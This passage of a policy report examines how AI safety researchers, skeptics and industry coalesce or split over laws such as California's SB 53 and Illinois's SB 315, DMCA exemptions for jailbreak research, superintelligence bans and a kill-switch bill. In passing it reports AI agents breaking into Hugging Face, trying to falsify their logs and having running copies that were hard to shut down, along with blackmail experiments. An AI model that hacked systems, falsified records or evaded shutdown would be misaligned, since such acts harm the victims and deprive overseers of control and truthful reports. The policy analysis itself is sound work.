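Many safety researchers are also missing from FLARE-AI. Its team lists four "AI safety organizations" among those it consulted: Humane Intelligence, Thorn, AI Village and the Frontier Model Forum. None of them is mainly concerned with AI escaping human control, and the Frontier Model Forum represents the companies. Gleave and Barton-Cooper supported the project afterward, from outside the team. Few of the people who built FLARE-AI come from the safety side, so it is a coalition mostly because it continues the work of the 34 authors.

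The harshest skeptics, including Zitron, Bender, Hanna and Gebru, wrote none of these papers. Marcus and Khlaaf weren't authors either, but the safe harbor proposal uses Marcus's report on suspended accounts as evidence, and the FLARE-AI paper cites Khlaaf for its definition of a hazard.

They may have had other work to do, and researchers can fix a jailbreak without Zitron's approval. But someone who thinks a company should never have released a product also has a reason not to help improve it. Longpre and colleagues argue that outside testing benefits AI companies by assisting their safety teams. Anyone who reports a hacking jailbreak to Anthropic's program is doing unpaid work for the company.

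## Have they campaigned together for laws?

A company can ignore a report from FLARE-AI or withdraw a promise not to sue researchers, but it can't ignore a law as easily. Some groups that worry about AI have campaigned for laws together, most clearly in California, where safety groups sponsored two bills with an organization that works on economic inequality. Illinois went furthest on outside audits, and the most visible backers there were a safety nonprofit and two AI companies. The best-known skeptics and ethics scholars are hard to find in either campaign.

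### The fight over blocking state laws

In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Amba Kak, who helps lead the AI Now Institute, testified against the moratorium in the House. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, drafted a letter against it that 141 organizations signed, among them Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology and a union of Google workers. Amodei opposed the moratorium in *The New York Times*. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

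Model security was among Amodei's reasons. He described the blackmail experiments and Google's finding that its newest model was getting close to being useful for cyberattacks. The signers of the Demand Progress letter were more concerned with accountability. They objected that a company could deliberately design a harmful algorithm and answer to nobody for it. This objection would cover a company that knowingly sold a model with poor guardrails, among many other cases.

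The letter shows that its signers coordinated. Kak's testimony and Amodei's column show only that people with different fears opposed the moratorium. The vote on it didn't depend on an alliance between them, since many Republican governors and state attorneys general also opposed it.

Supporters of blocking state laws tried again that fall with the annual defense bill. When that failed, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. States kept legislating. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, reports that lawmakers in Illinois gave Congress's inaction as their reason. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI now supports similar laws in several states as an unofficial national standard, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism".

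### California's two attempts

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to test it for dangerous abilities, such as attacking critical infrastructure, and to prevent people from misusing those abilities. Fortune (2024) listed Hinton and Bengio among the bill's supporters.

In California, a bill's sponsors include outside groups that help write it and work to get it passed, which takes far more effort than signing a letter. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee named three for SB 1047: the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on poverty and corporate power. Encode belonged to both camps. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020 to oppose a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk-scoring algorithms.

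Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm told KQED that people could support California's SB 1047 without finding a machine takeover plausible. He pointed to hackers who might use AI to take down critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

The campaign continued with SB 53, a milder bill that Newsom signed a year later. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored it with the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI safety laws. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes support from labor, civil society, safety groups and Anthropic. Supporters included the Service Employees International Union and TechEquity Action, which works on how technology affects tenants and workers. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reports that OpenAI opposed the bill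 and asked for a national policy instead.

SB 53 also offered something to people who weren't worried about catastrophe. It protected whistleblowers and set up a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, which a supporter quoted by Encode contrasted with resources "currently enjoyed by a tiny handful of wealthy tech companies". To get the bill passed, its backers accepted concessions, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and the loss of whistleblower protection for contractors.

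The California campaign meets the test for a coalition, because groups with different concerns agreed on a specific text and spent two years working for it. But a labor union and an antipoverty group are different from the scholars who had argued with the safety side since 2023. The campaign does show that organizations concerned with present harms will work on a bill about catastrophe if it also contains something they want.

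New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025 as well. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that lawmakers originally voted to require outside audits, but negotiators dropped the requirement in talks that industry heavily influenced.

### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. Its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. From 2028, these companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon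 of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

Following the idea of marginal risk, the act doesn't count information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than a large AI model. A company therefore can't excuse dangerous answers by pointing to a competitor's chatbot, though it may point to a textbook. This avoids the problem of a long series of releases, each only slightly worse than the last.

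Every year, the company must hire an outside auditor to check that it has complied. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the company may keep the documents on its premises and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a redacted copy and a summary.

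The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough power. Nguyen and colleagues found that a similar assessment was missing from METR's work on the Hugging Face attack. An auditor would have good reason to ask who decided to resume OpenAI's tests on July 7.

The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. On paper, the ban covers both companies that play down a danger, which is safety researchers' main complaint, and companies that exaggerate one, which is skeptics' main complaint. Proving that an announcement was misleading hype would be difficult, however.

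The audit's greatest weakness is that the company writes the framework. Suppose it promises to have experts attack each new model before release. The experts find a universal jailbreak, the company records it and releases the model, and the auditor confirms that the testing took place. Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, acknowledged on the day of the signing that a company could do everything it promised and still release something dangerous (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). As a next step, he wants outsiders to judge whether models are ready for release.

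Vague promises are even easier to keep. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights gives the example of a company writing that it "may also solicit external expert input", a promise that no auditor could show it had broken.

### A jailbreak is not an incident

Illinois requires companies to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours of learning enough to believe it has happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York also allows 72 hours for reports to the state, while California allows 15 days (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

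The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. The table applies the act's definition to some real and imagined events.

| Event | Must the company report it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testers find a universal jailbreak within hours | No | A jailbreak alone is not on the list |
| A jailbroken model gives expert help with a chemical weapon that injures 60 people | Yes | A catastrophic risk has caused harm |
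| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No | Theft counts only if it leads to death or injury |
| Agents break into Hugging Face and try to falsify their logs | Possibly | Deceiving the developer counts if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk |

The last case is difficult because nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. A company could argue that clumsy attempts to edit logs didn't show much extra danger. Safety researchers would probably disagree, but the company decides first whether to report. California's law was already in force when the attack happened, and KQED headlined a report on the attack with the words "Slipped Past California's AI Law".

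Illinois may learn of such problems another way, because companies must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. These models would include prototypes the companies never intend to sell, like the one that did most of the hacking. Members of the public can also report incidents.

Little of this will reach outside researchers, because the act exempts incident reports and the summaries on internal models from public-records requests. Starting in 2029, the state will publish an annual report containing only anonymous, combined information about incidents. NPR Illinois' *AI security debate emerges as “one of the most important issues”* (2026) describes criticism of these exemptions, which supporters defended as necessary for cybersecurity and trade secrets. A full description of an unfixed flaw would help attackers,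 but the annual report won't even show outsiders whether one company has more incidents than another.

### Who fought for SB 315

WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Wisor all testified for the bill, and that Wisor said the companies had been allowed to "grade their own homework". The Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0.

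OpenAI's support was awkward because it had recently backed another Illinois bill, which would have limited developers' liability for catastrophes. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told WIRED that backing that whole bill had been an oversight and that the company had never supported the liability shield. SB 315 has no such shield, but lawmakers added a provision that it gives private citizens no new right to sue. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

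The main opponents were trade groups, including NetChoice, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, which lists Google, Apple, Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz as partners. The groups said they accepted the aim of making AI safer but objected to the audits. NetChoice argued in its testimony to the House that companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards" (Bos, 2026, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). A Republican senator also objected that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor.

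Lawmakers responded to the senator by amending the bill. The final version requires auditors with proven competence and experience working with experts on frontier models. *Illinois Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Accountability Bill* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that the changes also responded to requests from Anthropic, the Secure AI Project and the state emergency agency. Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, thought small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the audits. WIRED reports that companies might also turn to METR and similar research groups.

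Bos is right that auditors have no accepted test for a frontier model's safety. But under the final version of the act, auditors mostly check whether a company did what it said it would, which is closer to ordinary auditing. The 18 months between the signing and the first audits also give people a reason to write standards they might not have written otherwise.

News reports of the hearings don't mention Marcus, Zitron, Bender, Gebru, Khlaaf or their organizations on either side. Some of them may have registered a position without speaking, as anyone can on an Illinois bill. The closest thing to an ethics scholar's view came from Jonathan Iwry, of the University of Pennsylvania's Accountable AI Lab. In a statement to reporters, he called the bill a positive development but a low baseline, and worried that its modest rules might become permanent. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human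 Rights also welcomed the audits and wanted other states to demand more. Both commented on the bill rather than campaigning for it with the Secure AI Project.

The contents of SB 315 may help explain who was missing. It deals only with catastrophes, so it would do nothing about a hiring tool that discriminates. Support from two of the largest companies may also have put off skeptics who think safety rules serve such companies. In California, the sponsors had offered a public computing cluster and won over a union, but Illinois's act has no equivalent to the cluster.

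### Could copyright law stop a jailbreaker?

People who test AI models have campaigned separately for a legal exemption. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing the digital locks on copyrighted works, including computer programs, and researchers worried that this might cover getting past a model's guardrails. The government can grant exemptions every three years and had already granted one for security research. In 2024, supporters asked for another to cover research on whether AI systems are trustworthy.

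Kevin Klyman and Shayne Longpre, who had helped write the safe harbor proposal, met the Copyright Office that August with the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group. They asked for protection for good-faith research "not limited to security or safety", according to the Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024). That wording would have protected researchers testing a chatbot for racial bias as well as those testing whether it could be made to give weapons advice. Opponents replied that nobody had identified the digital locks that researchers needed to bypass, as IBM's *Debate rages over DMCA Section 1201 exemption for generative AI* reports.

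The Copyright Office refused the request in October 2024, although the federal telecommunications agency had recommended an exemption. The office concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. But it also said that using jailbreak prompts or prompt injection doesn't by itself violate section 1201. The Hacking Policy Council had asked for that clarification, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office*.

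The clarification doesn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account, and researchers can still face claims under other laws. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin for security researchers, describes a July case in which a federal judge ordered a firm to take down research on an iPhone flaw after another company alleged that the work drew on its trade secrets and broke a former contractor's agreement. A copyright exemption wouldn't have helped the firm, and it wouldn't help someone who had signed an AI company's nondisclosure agreement.

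A new round opened in June 2026. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sorts the proposals for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Its summary names only the one on repairs, so it is unclear whether anyone has asked again on behalf of AI researchers. Supporters' first comments are due on December 7, and opponents have until February 22, 2027. The head of the office intends to recommend renewing the existing exemption for security research.

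Klyman and Longpre's meeting with the Hacking Policy Council was joint lobbying for a specific demand, but it brought together academic researchers and the security industry. It is much weaker evidence that people who think AI is oversold have cooperated with people who fear it will take over.

### Why a ban splits people who agree on audits

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. Bengio and Hinton signed, along with people from opposing political sides, such as Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, President Trump's chief strategist.

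Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much more detailed proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. According to *Reason*, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it.

People can support an audit while expecting opposite results. Zitron might hope that an auditor would find a company's claims inflated, while Bengio might expect the same auditor to find dangers that the company had played down. But a ban on superintelligence makes sense only to someone who thinks people might build it. Anyone who calls superintelligence a fantasy would consider the ban pointless and possibly harmful, since investors would take it as a sign that Congress believes the companies' sales pitch. Bender and Hanna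 argue that warnings advertise AI, and the same argument applies to a law.

Narayanan and Kapoor take AI more seriously, but their policy of strengthening society's defenses also gives them a reason to oppose a ban. An audit fits that policy because it is useful even if only some companies submit to it, whereas a ban could fail if a single capable country or company ignored it.

Deciding which AI to ban is another problem. A ban on only machines far beyond today's would do nothing about the harms that ethics scholars study, but one that includes precursors may cover products that millions of people already use. *Reason* argues that the Sanders–Casar bill would ban such products. Casar has since called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, but Kokotajlo's team has long disagreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about how much self-improvement would change.

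Calling for a ban also loses the safety side some of its allies. Anthropic and OpenAI could support audits in Illinois because audits let them keep building. Johnston reports that in July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies endorsed finding ways to pace development. Employees can want that and keep working at these companies, but they would find it hard to stay while campaigning to outlaw their employer's main project.

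A bipartisan bill from July shows how lawmakers can avoid the argument about superintelligence. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. According to *Policy Pulse*, the bill would require large developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and would fine them up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. People who think agents are just badly controlled software can also want an off switch. Providing one may be harder than it sounds, since OpenAI needed until July 29 to find the last copy of its models still running.

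### The White House deadline

The White House has also adopted the idea of outside auditors. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

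The accord brings auditors in a year before Illinois's requirement begins, and it covers Google, a partner in a trade group that fought that requirement. If the companies find six sets of auditors by December 31, that will also weaken the claim that qualified auditors don't exist. But the companies will have to choose auditors before they know the standards. The accord is also voluntary, whereas Illinois can fine a company that refuses an audit.

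It is too early to report a settled view from either side, because the White House announced the deadline only recently. Public Citizen earlier demanded enforceable standards, so a voluntary promise probably won't satisfy it. Checks on internal controls would also fall short of what Alexander and Wisor have asked for.

Karpf's question about who pays the evaluators will also come up again. He already doubts the independence of METR, which the companies could choose. If they choose accounting firms instead, his comparison with Arthur Andersen, itself an accounting firm, will apply directly.
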